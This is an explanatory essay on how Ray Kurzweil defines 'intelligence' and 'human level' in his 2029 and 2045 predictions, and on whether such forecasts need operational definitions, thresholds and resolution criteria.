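# Ray Kurzweil's use of the word "intelligence" in predictions about machines, and whether such predictions need an operational definition

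## Kurzweil's predictions and the idea of an operational definition

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and writer. Since 1999 he has predicted that computers will reach the level of human intelligence by 2029. Since 2005 he has also predicted that around 2045 people will merge with artificial intelligence and multiply their own intelligence many times over, a change he calls the singularity. Much of the argument about these predictions concerns the word "intelligence", which critics say Kurzweil uses so loosely that nobody could tell whether he had been right. These critics usually want an operational definition, which specifies the procedure or observation that decides whether a term applies.

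Kurzweil studied computer science and literature at MIT and became known for his reading machines. He built a print-to-speech machine for blind people in the 1970s and early speech recognition software in the 1980s, according to TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He won the $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize in 2001 for the reading technology (MIT SHASS, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, 2025). He also built music synthesizers, one of them in response to a challenge from Stevie Wonder, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. In recent years he has worked at Google as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary.

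In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil recalls concluding as an inventor in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began to plot how fast computers and related technologies were improving. From these plots he drew what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he estimates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation.

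Anyone can check computing power per dollar against prices and machine speeds, but the chart does not measure intelligence. Kurzweil granted in 2005 that computer capacity is an enabling factor for intelligence but not the only thing that determines it, so a forecast about intelligence needs more than the price of computation.

### The dated predictions

These are the main claims, with the book or talk each comes from:

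- *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990): a computer will beat the world chess champion before 2000. The book looked at how many moves ahead a player must see to be champion, as Kurzweil (2000) explained in the magazine *Partisan Review*. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, gives the deadline as 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.
- *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999): by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from people.
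- *The Singularity Is Near* (2005): computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, and the singularity will come around 2045.
- *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024): the same two dates. In a radio interview that June, Science Friday asked whether they still stood. Kurzweil kept both, adding that a machine would probably pass the Turing test sooner than 2029.
- A lecture at MIT in October 2025: by 2045 human intelligence will "expand a millionfold", in the words that MIT SHASS reported.
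- September 2026: Kurzweil was still holding to 2029 and 2045, according to a Hungarian news item, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

The chess prediction was easy to judge because chess has rules and a recognised champion, and Deep Blue beat the champion in a six-game match by three and a half points to two and a half. Someone could still dispute the prediction, because Kurzweil has also worded it as the world chess champion being a computer by the end of the decade, and Deep Blue never held the title. But the gap is small, and both sides would know exactly which event they were arguing about.

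Accounts differ on what is supposed to happen in 2029. In Kurzweil's retelling of the 1999 prediction, a machine passes a Turing test. In TIME's retelling, computers match human intelligence in every domain. On the podcast Moonshots, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil said, "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of tasks, usually compared with human ability. A program might pass for a person in conversation but be far worse than people at surgery or plumbing, so these three versions could come true in three different years.

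Kurzweil's scoring of his older forecasts has already run into this problem. In his 2010 review, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and graded 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. A critic had marked as false his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil marked it true because people carried computers in shirt pockets and wore iPod nanos as pins, though counting a phone in a pocket as "embedded" is generous. He and the critic could agree on which devices people wore in 2009 and still give opposite verdicts, because they disagree about what the words cover. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, an article critical of his record, includes this complaint in its title.

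If "personal computer" can cause that much difficulty, "intelligence" will cause more.

### General definition, operational definition and threshold

A general definition describes what a thing is without specifying how to test for it. For example, a general definition of "unemployed" is being out of work and wanting work. This is easy to understand but too vague for the monthly count of unemployed people, because it does not settle whether to include a retired teacher who would go back for the right school, or a student who sent off one application in the spring.

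The US Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore uses an operational definition. Interviewers put a fixed set of questions to a sample of households. They record people as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. (People on temporary layoff who expect a recall count even if they have not looked.) The unemployment rate is then

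unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed).

A threshold is the level at which a prediction counts as fulfilled. The official US unemployment rate peaked at 10.0 percent in October 2009. By that rate, a forecast made in early 2008 that unemployment would reach 9 percent by the end of 2009 was right, and a forecast of 11 percent was wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a broader measure, which includes people who want a job and have looked in the past year but not in the past month, and part-time workers who want full-time hours. That measure was about 17 percent in the same month, so the 11 percent forecast was right by the broader measure, even though the state of the economy was the same.

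A threshold such as "11 percent" is therefore useful only once the forecaster says what it is a percentage of and who does the counting. Even then, an operational definition doesn't always capture what people meant. The official unemployment rate, for example, leaves out a worker who stopped looking two months ago because there were no jobs to find, though that worker is out of work in any ordinary sense. Economists can accept this, partly because they know about the gap and have a second measure that covers some of it.

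Kurzweil's 2029 prediction can be broken down in the same way. "Human-level AI", meaning AI that matches people, is a general definition. It is loose because speakers differ on which people and which tasks they mean. A Turing test is the procedure, and the threshold would be the share of judges the machine must fool after questioning of a given length. When forecasters or bettors write all this down beforehand, they call the result resolution criteria, the rules by which someone will later judge the forecast true or false.

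Kurzweil's date for the singularity also depends on a threshold he chose. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the reasoning of the 2005 book. Kurzweil expected that by the early 2030s, the computing power added each year would roughly equal the capacity of all living human brains. He judged that expansion of intelligence not yet profound enough to call the singularity, which he placed in the mid-2040s, when the yearly addition would be a billion times as large as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the disruption should come only at this higher level. If he had chosen the lower one, the same hardware projections would have given a date more than ten years earlier.

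### Bridgman and Turing

The demand for operational definitions comes from physics. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman set it out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), in response to Einstein's work on simultaneity. Before 1905, physicists assumed that two distant events either happen at the same moment or do not, and they saw no need to ask how anyone would find out. Einstein described a procedure using clocks and light signals, and showed that observers moving relative to one another would disagree about which events were simultaneous, even if each followed the procedure correctly. Bridgman concluded that physicists had gone wrong by relying on a concept without a procedure for applying it, and he wanted to prevent them from doing so again.

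Bridgman's remedy was to treat a concept as "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. To find the length of a table, a person lays a measuring rod along it end over end and counts. Nobody can do that with the distance to a star, which astronomers work out from angles and light. Because the operations differ, Bridgman held that these are strictly speaking two concepts, and that physicists may call both "length" only because the two procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever both are possible. He added that a question has no meaning if no operation could answer it, even in principle. Philosophers soon objected to the claim that a concept is nothing more than its procedure. People still use the phrase "operational definition", but now mostly in a weaker sense, to mean a stated way of deciding whether a word applies, whatever else the word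 may mean.

Alan Turing took a similar approach to thinking machines in 1950, though he did not cite Bridgman. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing saw that the answer would depend on what "machine" and "think" mean. He remarked that if ordinary usage determined their meaning, the way to answer the question would be an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with another one rather than offer a better definition.

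Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a question about a party game, which he called the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

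Most later versions drop the man and the woman and ask judges to tell a machine from people. In the basic form Kurzweil describes, human judges converse by instant message with a machine and with some human participants, known as foils, without seeing any of them. The judges may ask about any subject. The machine passes if, after a certain time, they cannot tell which respondent it was.

"A certain time" could be five minutes or a whole day, and the basic form of the test also doesn't specify how many judges there are, whether they know anything about AI, who the foils are, or how many judges have to be wrong. Kurzweil observes that Turing did not specify how to run the test. But Turing did give figures in one forecast, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The forecast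 includes a procedure, a threshold and a rough date, and most later predictions about machine intelligence have not included all three. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor later wrote much stricter rules for a bet.

Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet play the game badly because it was too unlike a person. Failing would therefore not prove much, though passing would be impressive. Kurzweil makes the related point that a program able to solve any mathematics problem instantly would have to hide that ability to pass, since it would otherwise give itself away. He infers that a machine able to pass will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. If so, machines would reach "human level" in many particular skills years before one passed the test.

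Kurzweil has not always distinguished passing the Turing test from being intelligent. *Chronology*, a timeline from his 1990 book, describes Turing's paper as giving a means of determining whether a machine is intelligent. By 2024 he was making the narrower claim that passing a valid Turing test means a machine has mastered language and commonsense reasoning as people possess them. Neither statement defines intelligence, and the second depends heavily on what counts as a "valid" test.

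Two questions remain. Did Kurzweil ever define "intelligence" and "human level" precisely enough that someone could follow a procedure to determine whether a machine meets the definitions? And does a prediction need definitions that precise, or are the general definitions people use for most purposes enough?

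## What Kurzweil means by intelligence and by human level

Kurzweil tried to define artificial intelligence in 1990 and published a definition of intelligence in 1999. These definitions are fairly consistent, but his predictions depend on his descriptions of "human level", which vary much more.

### Definitions from 1990 to 2025

In *Glossary*, a section of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) for readers new to computing, Kurzweil describes artificial intelligence broadly as the study of intelligence as a collection of information-processing tasks. He also lists some alternative definitions. AI could be the field that tries to make machines do things people consider to require intelligence, the effort to make machines smarter and, secondarily, to understand what intelligence is, or the study of the computational connection between action and perception. Only the last definition avoids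 the words "intelligence" and "smarter", and the glossary has no entry for "intelligence" itself.

Under the version that refers to what people "consider" to require intelligence, a program can stop counting as AI when people change their minds. Kurzweil complained about such a change in March 2025 on the podcast *Intelligent Machines*. He recalled that people once treated chess as a creative feat beyond any computer, then decided it was not so significant once computers could beat everyone (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025).

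Kurzweil's next definition doesn't have this problem. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, quote it from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999): "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Lucas (2005), in the blog post *Kurzweil's Consciousness*, lists other descriptions from the book, including the ability to recognize and create patterns and order, and evolution's "grandest creation", which is more praise than definition. Kurzweil was still using the definition about goals and limited resources in 2025.

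Suppose two couriers have identical vans and the same forty parcels to deliver. One plans a shorter route and finishes by noon on half a tank of fuel, while the other drives until evening. By Kurzweil's definition, the first courier is more intelligent, at least about routes, because they achieve the same goal with less time and fuel. The definition would apply equally well if one courier were a computer, because it doesn't assume that thinking has to happen in a brain. This makes it useful for comparing people with machines.

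Kurzweil's definition is harder to apply when the competitors use different resources. In the 1997 chess match, Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider only a handful. Both had the same time on the clock, so if time is the resource that counts, Deep Blue used it better. If electricity counts, Kasparov played almost as well using a tiny fraction as much, and could reasonably be called the more intelligent player even though he lost. Kurzweil does not say which resources count or how to weigh them. This matters for his argument because his forecasts start from computing power getting cheaper, and having more of a resource is different from using a limited amount of it well.

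Kurzweil's definition is a normal one in AI research. Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, 18 of them from AI researchers, including themselves, and many of those 18 are close to Kurzweil's. John McCarthy, who helped to found the field, called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Marvin Minsky, whom Kurzweil describes as his mentor, called it "the ability to solve hard problems". Across the whole collection, Legg and Hutter found that definitions tend to mention an agent dealing with an environment, its success at some goal, and its ability to adapt to different goals and environments.

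Kurzweil's definition covers achieving goals but not adapting to different ones. A program that did one job superbly and nothing else would be intelligent by this definition. That is an acceptable use of the word, but the definition cannot distinguish a chess program from the kind of machine he predicts for 2029.

In the March 2025 interview, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, one of the podcast's hosts, asked Kurzweil whether he had a definition of intelligence, even a generic one. Kurzweil said he had dealt with a few in his books, then called intelligence "a way of using limited resources to solve a problem". He added that someone has more of it the faster they solve the problem and the more sophisticated the problems they can solve. Unlike his 1999 definition, this one refers to problems instead of goals and omits "optimally". The 1999 definition included speed implicitly, by counting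 time among the limited resources, but Kurzweil now makes speed an explicit measure of how much intelligence someone has. He also adds the difficulty of the problems as a measure, which brings him closer to Minsky.

Later in the same interview, Kurzweil described a friend who spent four days comparing two books, then gave the job to a large language model, which took 40 seconds. She thought the model had done it better. By the 2025 definition this is impressive, because the model was thousands of times faster at a fairly sophisticated task. But the only evidence about quality is the friend's opinion of the model's work relative to her own, and Kurzweil does not say what made one comparison better than the other.

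Kurzweil has defined intelligence at least twice, in ordinary terms that other researchers would recognise, so the charge that he never defines it is false. But his definitions are general, and none of them comes with a test. They do not settle every comparison, even in principle. Suppose one program answers a thousand school arithmetic questions in a second, and another takes a week to prove a difficult theorem. Kurzweil gives no rule for weighing the first program's speed against the difficulty of the problem the second one solves.

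Most of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection have the same limitation. An exception is the psychologist Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, which points to a procedure. Kurzweil is therefore no vaguer about the word than most people who have tried to define it, but the vagueness is a particular problem for him because he attaches a year to his claim. When he predicts what will happen in that year, he compares machines with people and no longer mentions limited resources.

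### Narrow AI

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil uses "narrow AI" for systems that match or exceed people at a specific task that once required human intelligence. The same idea appears in the 1990 book under other names. Its glossary describes an expert system as a program that performs a specialized, difficult task at the level of a human expert. The first was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic compounds from laboratory measurements. Kurzweil notes that chemistry is a very large domain, but that this kind of analysis was narrow enough for DENDRAL to handle. He borrowed the psychiatric term "idiot savant" for a system that is brilliant in one small area and poor elsewhere.

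Kurzweil therefore applied "human level" to narrow systems from the start, one task at a time. In *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, a chapter of the same book, he proposes testing for it with domain-specific Turing tests, in which a computer has to pass for human only within one area. He also reports one that he ran on poetry.

Kurzweil wrote a program, the Kurzweil Cybernetic Poet, that analysed poems by human authors, built a model of their word sequences and used it to write new stanzas. He asked 16 judges to decide whether each of 28 stanzas was written by a human or a computer. The program had written 16 of them, and the other 12 were by poets whose work it had analysed: Shelley, T. S. Eliot, William Carlos Williams and Kurzweil himself. The 13 adults were right 63 percent of the time and the three children 48 percent, which is about the result expected from random guessing.

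Whether the program passed depends on the threshold. By the 70 percent threshold in Turing's 1950 forecast, it passed with both adults and children. If passing means that judges can't tell the difference at all, it passed only with the children, because the adults did somewhat better than chance. Kurzweil asked, "At what score do we consider the human judges to have been fooled?" He did not choose a score, and concluded only that the program had achieved "some level of success".

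A single stanza is also easy to fake, particularly in modern verse, where readers expect some strangeness. Kurzweil granted that whole poems would be harder, because they have to make sense from one stanza to the next.

Kurzweil thought that computers in 1990 were starting to succeed at many domain-specific tests, but that the full Turing test was out of reach because it required too many high-level skills in a single system. On this view, the difference between narrow AI and human-level AI is mostly how many things one system can do. The glossary has an entry for "multiple experts", a group of specialized programs combined to be more general than any one of them. In 2025 Kurzweil made a similar point about language models, which can call on other software when needed. He would presumably accept a machine assembled in this way as human-level if its parts could together do enough different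 things.

### The remark about poets

In June 2024, a public misunderstanding arose over how wide a range of abilities a machine needs to count as human level, and how good it must be at each.

On 13 June, Wired published an interview with Kurzweil by the journalist Steven Levy, which Mind Matters' *Is It Sinking In?* (2024) quotes at length. When Levy asked how we will know when AGI is here, Kurzweil called it a very good question. He said ChatGPT's poetry was not bad but did not match that of the best human poets. He wasn't sure whether AI would reach that level by 2029, but said it would by 2032. He added that it might take a few more years, but that AI keeps improving and so "anything you can define will be achieved".

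The psychologist and technology writer Gary Marcus (2024) took this as a retreat. His essay of 15 June, *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun*, argued that people in the industry were quietly lowering their expectations. His main evidence was the interview and a remark by OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the models inside the company's labs were not far ahead of the public ones. Marcus wrote that Kurzweil had projected AGI for 2029 as recently as his TED talk in April, but had now pushed the date back to 2032 for the first time, and had "seemingly dropped the standard for AGI from general intelligence to writing topnotch poetry". Mind Matters, a site sceptical that machines will ever think like people, repeated the story under the heading that even Kurzweil was sounding less sure.

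Kurzweil emailed Marcus on 22 June to say that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction. He still defined AGI as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and still expected it by 2029. He explained that matching the best human poets was a higher bar for writing than a "mere" AGI would reach, and so might take longer.

Marcus accepted this at once. He put the email at the top of his essay, saying that it somewhat undermined the thesis, and published a separate correction. In the correction, he gave Kurzweil credit for sticking to his position and stood by his own prediction that AGI would not arrive by 2029.

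Kurzweil was right about the date. He told Levy that AI might not match the best poets by 2029. The timing also counts against the idea that he retreated from 2029 after his TED talk. Levy writes that he and Kurzweil learned of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death minutes before they met. Kahneman died in late March 2024, so Kurzweil probably made the remark about 2032 before the April talk, in which he repeated 2029.

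But Marcus's mistake was easy to make. When asked how to recognise AGI, Kurzweil talked about poets, so a reader would naturally suppose that poets were part of his answer. If Kurzweil had replied in June as he did in his email, Marcus would have had no reason to misread him.

Marcus thought that the supposed new standard, top-class poetry, was lower than general intelligence, and Kurzweil thought that it was higher. Both descriptions make sense. Poetry is one skill among thousands, so a machine that had mastered only poetry would be far from general. But almost no educated person can write poetry at the highest level, so a machine could be very general without being able to do so. A threshold for AGI needs to specify both the range of tasks and the level of performance, and "human level" alone specifies neither.

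### The thresholds side by side

Kurzweil's email made his definition seem settled, but his other statements are less consistent. One comes from Science Friday's radio segment *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), broadcast the day after the Wired interview came out. He gave two more to the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, in an interview that ZME Science quotes. Others come from Lex Fridman's podcast in September 2022, the TWiT interview, and an October 2024 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, which the website LifeArchitect transcribes.

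| Date | Source | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Lex Fridman's podcast | Pass the Turing test |
| 14 June 2024 | Science Friday | AGI: do anything a human can do (with the Turing test as a separate milestone for the same year) |
| 22 June 2024 | Email to Marcus | AGI: perform any cognitive task an educated human can |
| 2024 | Observer, in ZME Science | Human level: match the most skilled humans in a given domain, and do so in most respects by 2029 |
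| 2024 | Observer, in ZME Science | AGI: do everything any human can do, but to a superior level |
| October 2024 | Diamandis interview, in LifeArchitect | Human level: match or beat any human at every single thing humans can do |
| March 2025 | TWiT | AGI: do what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time |

All of these have the same date, 2029. (The machine-made transcript of the March 2025 interview has "2020" for the last one, but Kurzweil gives 2029 several times in the same conversation.)

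Some imaginary systems show how far apart the thresholds are:

- A chatbot talks exactly like an easy-going retired bus driver, and judges who compare it with real people can't pick it out. It has no idea how to keep a small company's accounts and can't learn. It passes a Turing test but fails the standard in the email to Marcus.
- Another system can do any desk work that an educated person can do, but it forgets from one hour to the next whether it has claimed to have children. It meets the standard in the email and would fail a long Turing test. Kurzweil himself said in March 2025 that a consistent personality was something the test required and machines had not quite achieved.
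- A third system has no body and works only through a screen. It could do every cognitive task there is and still be unable to wash a frying pan, so it would meet the standard in the email but not the one Kurzweil gave to Science Friday eight days earlier.
- A fourth matches the best people in nine professions out of ten and is hopeless in the tenth. This might well be human level "in most respects". It is not yet an expert in every field.
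- A fifth is as good as a capable practitioner in every field, including poetry, but a few hundred people are better than it at each thing. It meets the March 2025 standard and fails the October 2024 one.

### Do the descriptions conflict?

Much of the variation disappears on a sympathetic reading. "Any cognitive task an educated human can" do might mean the tasks one typical graduate can do, which include writing a decent report but not reading an X-ray or drafting a patent. It might also mean any task that at least one educated person can do, which would include X-rays and patents because radiologists and patent lawyers are educated. On the second reading, the email is close to the March 2025 standard of an expert in every field. TeamDay, summarizing a separate interview with Diamandis, also reports that Kurzweil's definition requires expertise across thousands of fields, not just average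 performance.

This gives Kurzweil a coherent position, in which a single AI system will have the competence of a trained professional in every field by 2029 but may take somewhat longer to match the most gifted people in a few fields. The remark about poets fits this position, as does part of the Observer interview, where he allows for a few years after 2029 when AI has not yet surpassed the top humans in a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or coming up with deep new philosophical insights. The threshold is demanding, and someone could test for it by choosing a list of professions and a standard for each.

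Other statements don't fit it. In the same Observer interview, Kurzweil said AGI means doing everything that any human can do, to a superior level, and that it sounds more difficult than human level but is "coming at the same time". He also allows that the best screenwriters may still be better than any machine in 2031. If they are, some humans will still do something better than machines, and AGI in this sense won't have arrived. He can avoid the contradiction if "any human" means an ordinary human, since a machine could outdo ordinary people at everything while being worse than a few great screenwriters at writing scripts.

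That reading is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's October 2024 conversation with Diamandis. The two agreed that human-level AI by 2029 meant the level of all humans, not of a typical one, and Kurzweil added that the AI would be comparable and better at whatever any human could do. The transcript is machine-made and mixes up the speakers in places, but the exchange is fairly clear. On this account, the 2029 prediction includes matching the best poets, which Kurzweil had excluded in his email to Marcus four months earlier. He had said something similar in 2023, when, according to Mind Matters, he told a technology conference that an AI reaching general human capability in 2029 would already have "surpassed us in every way".

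So the email was accurate about the date but only partly accurate about the definition. Kurzweil seems to imagine the 2029 machine in two ways, as matching a trained person at everything and as surpassing everyone at everything. He switches between the two without saying so, probably because he thinks the second will soon follow the first. If he is right, the difference will matter little in the long run, but it could still decide whether the prediction comes true by 2029.

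Kurzweil's method for arriving at 2029 helps to explain why the year stays the same while his description of the milestone changes. He told Science Friday that he had estimated the computation needed to do what human beings can do, about a trillion calculations per second, and had read the year off his chart of computing power per dollar. That method produces one date for "what human beings can do", with no separate dates for a competent accountant, a great poet or a machine that can pass for a person in conversation. It gives him no reason to change the year when he redescribes the milestone, and he was still holding to 2029 in September 2026. He gives different skills different dates only when someone asks him about a particular skill, as Levy did.

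### The Stanford conference

The same ambiguity affects Kurzweil's story about how his forecast was received, because the milestone he describes changes from one telling to the next. He says that Stanford held a conference in 2000 to examine his prediction, and that the experts agreed the milestone would come but expected it to take about a hundred years, while he alone said thirty.

On Science Friday in June 2024, Kurzweil began the story by saying he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI for 2029. He said that about a thousand people came and everybody agreed that "this" would happen, estimating on average that it would take a hundred years, with some saying several hundred. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed by LifeArchitect, he said that several hundred experts came and about 80 percent agreed that we would reach AGI. In the TWiT interview that month, he said that several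 hundred experts thought computers would be able to pass the Turing test, though not within 30 years.

Anyone might misremember the attendance figures after 25 years. The change of milestone is more important, because the point of the story is that Kurzweil saw further than the experts did. An expert at Stanford might have expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2040 and to match experts in every field by 2100. That expert would belong with the hundred-year consensus if the question was about AGI, but would be only about ten years more cautious than Kurzweil if it was about the Turing test.

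The milestone also determines what would show the consensus to be wrong. If the experts predicted that passing the Turing test would take a hundred years, a machine that clearly passed one in 2029 would mean they were off by about seventy years. If they predicted a hundred years for AGI, the same event would settle neither their forecast nor Kurzweil's AGI forecast. Comparing the two properly would require the wording of the question the experts answered in 2000, which Kurzweil does not give in any of these accounts.

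## The millionfold claim and the objection that intelligence has no single scale

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 compares machines with people. For 2045, he also predicts how many times intelligence will multiply, although the number varies. In his MIT lecture of October 2025, it was a million. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), it is a billion for the machines built in 2045. The book's first chapter gives a factor of "trillions of trillions" for the end of the century, relative to unaided human intelligence. A millionfold increase must be an increase in some quantity, and the book shows which quantity Kurzweil has in mind.

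### The 2005 calculation

Kurzweil measures computers and brains in calculations per second, or cps. He estimates the brain's capacity by scaling up from parts of it that researchers had already imitated in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the image-processing layer of the retina, which contains 0.02 grams of neurons. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions per second. Similar reasoning gave 10¹⁴ cps when based on hearing and 10¹⁵ when based on the cerebellum. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thought that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹, but that reproducing what the brain does would not require so much detail.

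The rest is arithmetic:

- **People:** 10¹⁶ cps per brain × 10¹⁰ people = 10²⁶ cps.
- **Machines:** in the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps. The world spends $10¹² (a trillion dollars) on computing in a year, which is 10⁹ lots of $1,000. So that year's machines supply 10²⁶ × 10⁹ = 10³⁵ cps.
- **Ratio:** 10³⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 10⁹, or a billion.

The multiplication is correct, but some of the inputs are shaky. If a brain needs 10¹⁹ cps, the human total is 10²⁹ and the ratio falls from a billion to a million. Kurzweil answers that a thousandfold error would delay the singularity by only about eight years, because computing is growing so fast. This is a fair defence of the approximate date, but not of the billionfold ratio he predicts for 2045.

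The price of computing is also uncertain, even within the book. In an appendix, Kurzweil fits a curve to twentieth-century computers and predicts that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps around 2049, not in the mid-2040s. For 2045 the same curve gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps, so that year's machines would have 24 million times the total human capacity instead of a billion times. Using the higher estimate for the brain as well lowers the ratio to 24,000.

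AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's production of machines with all living brains, when he presumably wants to compare brains with all the machines in use. This probably matters little, because computers last only a few years and, if capacity is growing as fast as he expects, the older ones add little to the total.

Every quantity in the calculation is a number of people, dollars or calculations per second. Kurzweil calls the result "the intelligence created per year", but he does not measure intelligence at any step. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, he also used calculations per second, putting humanity's biological intelligence at 10²⁶ and saying that machine intelligence was then a million times less. In the book's epilogue, he puts the universe's capacity to support intelligence at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

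Kurzweil has also made the claim without mentioning intelligence. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that computers would be a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Anyone with a list of computer prices and speeds could check that forecast.

### Whether more computing is more intelligence

One of Kurzweil's own examples shows that something can compute a great deal without being intelligent. In the chapter that contains the calculation, he estimates that the atoms in an ordinary one-kilogram rock perform about 10⁴² calculations per second, if every change of state counts as a calculation. This is ten million billion times his figure for the whole human race. The rock still does no useful computation, because its atoms are not organised to do anything.

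Kurzweil therefore distinguishes useful computation from the rest. He says that if a simpler method would produce the same result, only the computation needed for that method should count. By this rule, he credits the brain with 10¹⁶ cps rather than 10¹⁹. But he makes no such deduction for the machines of the 2040s, and could hardly have done so, since nobody knew what programs they would run. So the billionfold ratio compares the useful capacity of brains with the total capacity of machines.

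His definition of intelligence creates another difficulty, because it mentions computing power as one of the limited resources, and having more of a resource is not the same as using it better.

*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book about AI, argues that gaining resources does not in itself make an agent more intelligent. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve far more of their goals, but few people would say that they had become more intelligent. The chapter therefore defines intelligence as what an agent can achieve divided by the resources it uses. If a machine gets a billion times more computing power and becomes a thousand times better at achieving its goals, its intelligence by this definition has fallen by a factor of a million.

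In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) quote Kurzweil's definition along with others that mention limited resources, and call this condition "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that it is superfluous if every real agent has limited resources anyway, and wrong if it implies that a rat with human abilities would be more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They would call such a rat more efficient, but not more intelligent.

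Kurzweil's 1999 definition is closer to the view that intelligence is what an agent achieves divided by the resources it uses. But his prediction for 2045 makes sense only on a view like Legg and Hutter's, where an agent that achieves more is more intelligent however much computing it uses. He has some good replies to this objection.

A machine's hardware is part of the machine. Nobody divides a student's exam mark by the number of neurons in the student's head, and if people merge with computers as Kurzweil expects, the extra computing will be part of them too. I think this argument works for an individual machine or person, but less well for the total, which also depends on how much the world spends on computers. If governments doubled their purchases of computers, the "intelligence created per year" would go up even if nobody had designed a better machine or written a better program.

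Kurzweil can also point to speed, which his 2025 definition explicitly includes. A mind that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, so "a millionfold" has a clear meaning for speed. But the definition also includes how difficult the problems are, and extra speed sometimes helps little with harder problems. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks every possibility needs 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. With a billion times as much computing, it can look almost six moves further, or three for each side. Good programs ignore most possibilities and would gain more. Other tasks, such as screening a long list of molecules for a possible drug, get the full benefit of extra speed.

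Kurzweil accepts that machine intelligence needs software as well as hardware. In the Edge talk, he said that without the right software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He expected the software to come from studying the brain. If it did, the machines of 2045 could run the equivalent of 10¹⁹ human minds, a billion for every person in his calculation. That would be a profound change, but it is less clear whether 10¹⁹ equally able minds would be more intelligent than one or would only do more work.

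### The objection to a single scale

Some critics argue that neither computing power nor any other single quantity could be a good measure of intelligence, because minds cannot all be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in 2017 that intelligence has no single scale, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog The Technium. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, but nobody has a scientific way to do it. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could, but it is worse than humans at most other things. Kelly thinks minds are bundles of many different abilities, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

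Kelly also argued that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially but the results were not. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth in AI itself, Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, like those in the hierarchy he sees in the brain's neocortex. Each new level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, so "we can expect to add levels linearly". He added that AI was not many levels short of the neocortex and that he was still comfortable with 2029.

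This reply supports the 2029 prediction but makes the later one much less dramatic. If each level takes ten times as much computing as the one before, a billion times as much computing adds nine levels, and if each takes a thousand times as much, it adds only three. Those levels might matter enormously, but "nine levels higher" is a very different claim from "a billion times more powerful", and Kurzweil doesn't say how to convert one into the other.

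In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection to a single scale more carefully. They observe that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence plots intelligence on the vertical axis against time. If minds cannot be ordered from less to more intelligent, the vertical axis must show something else.

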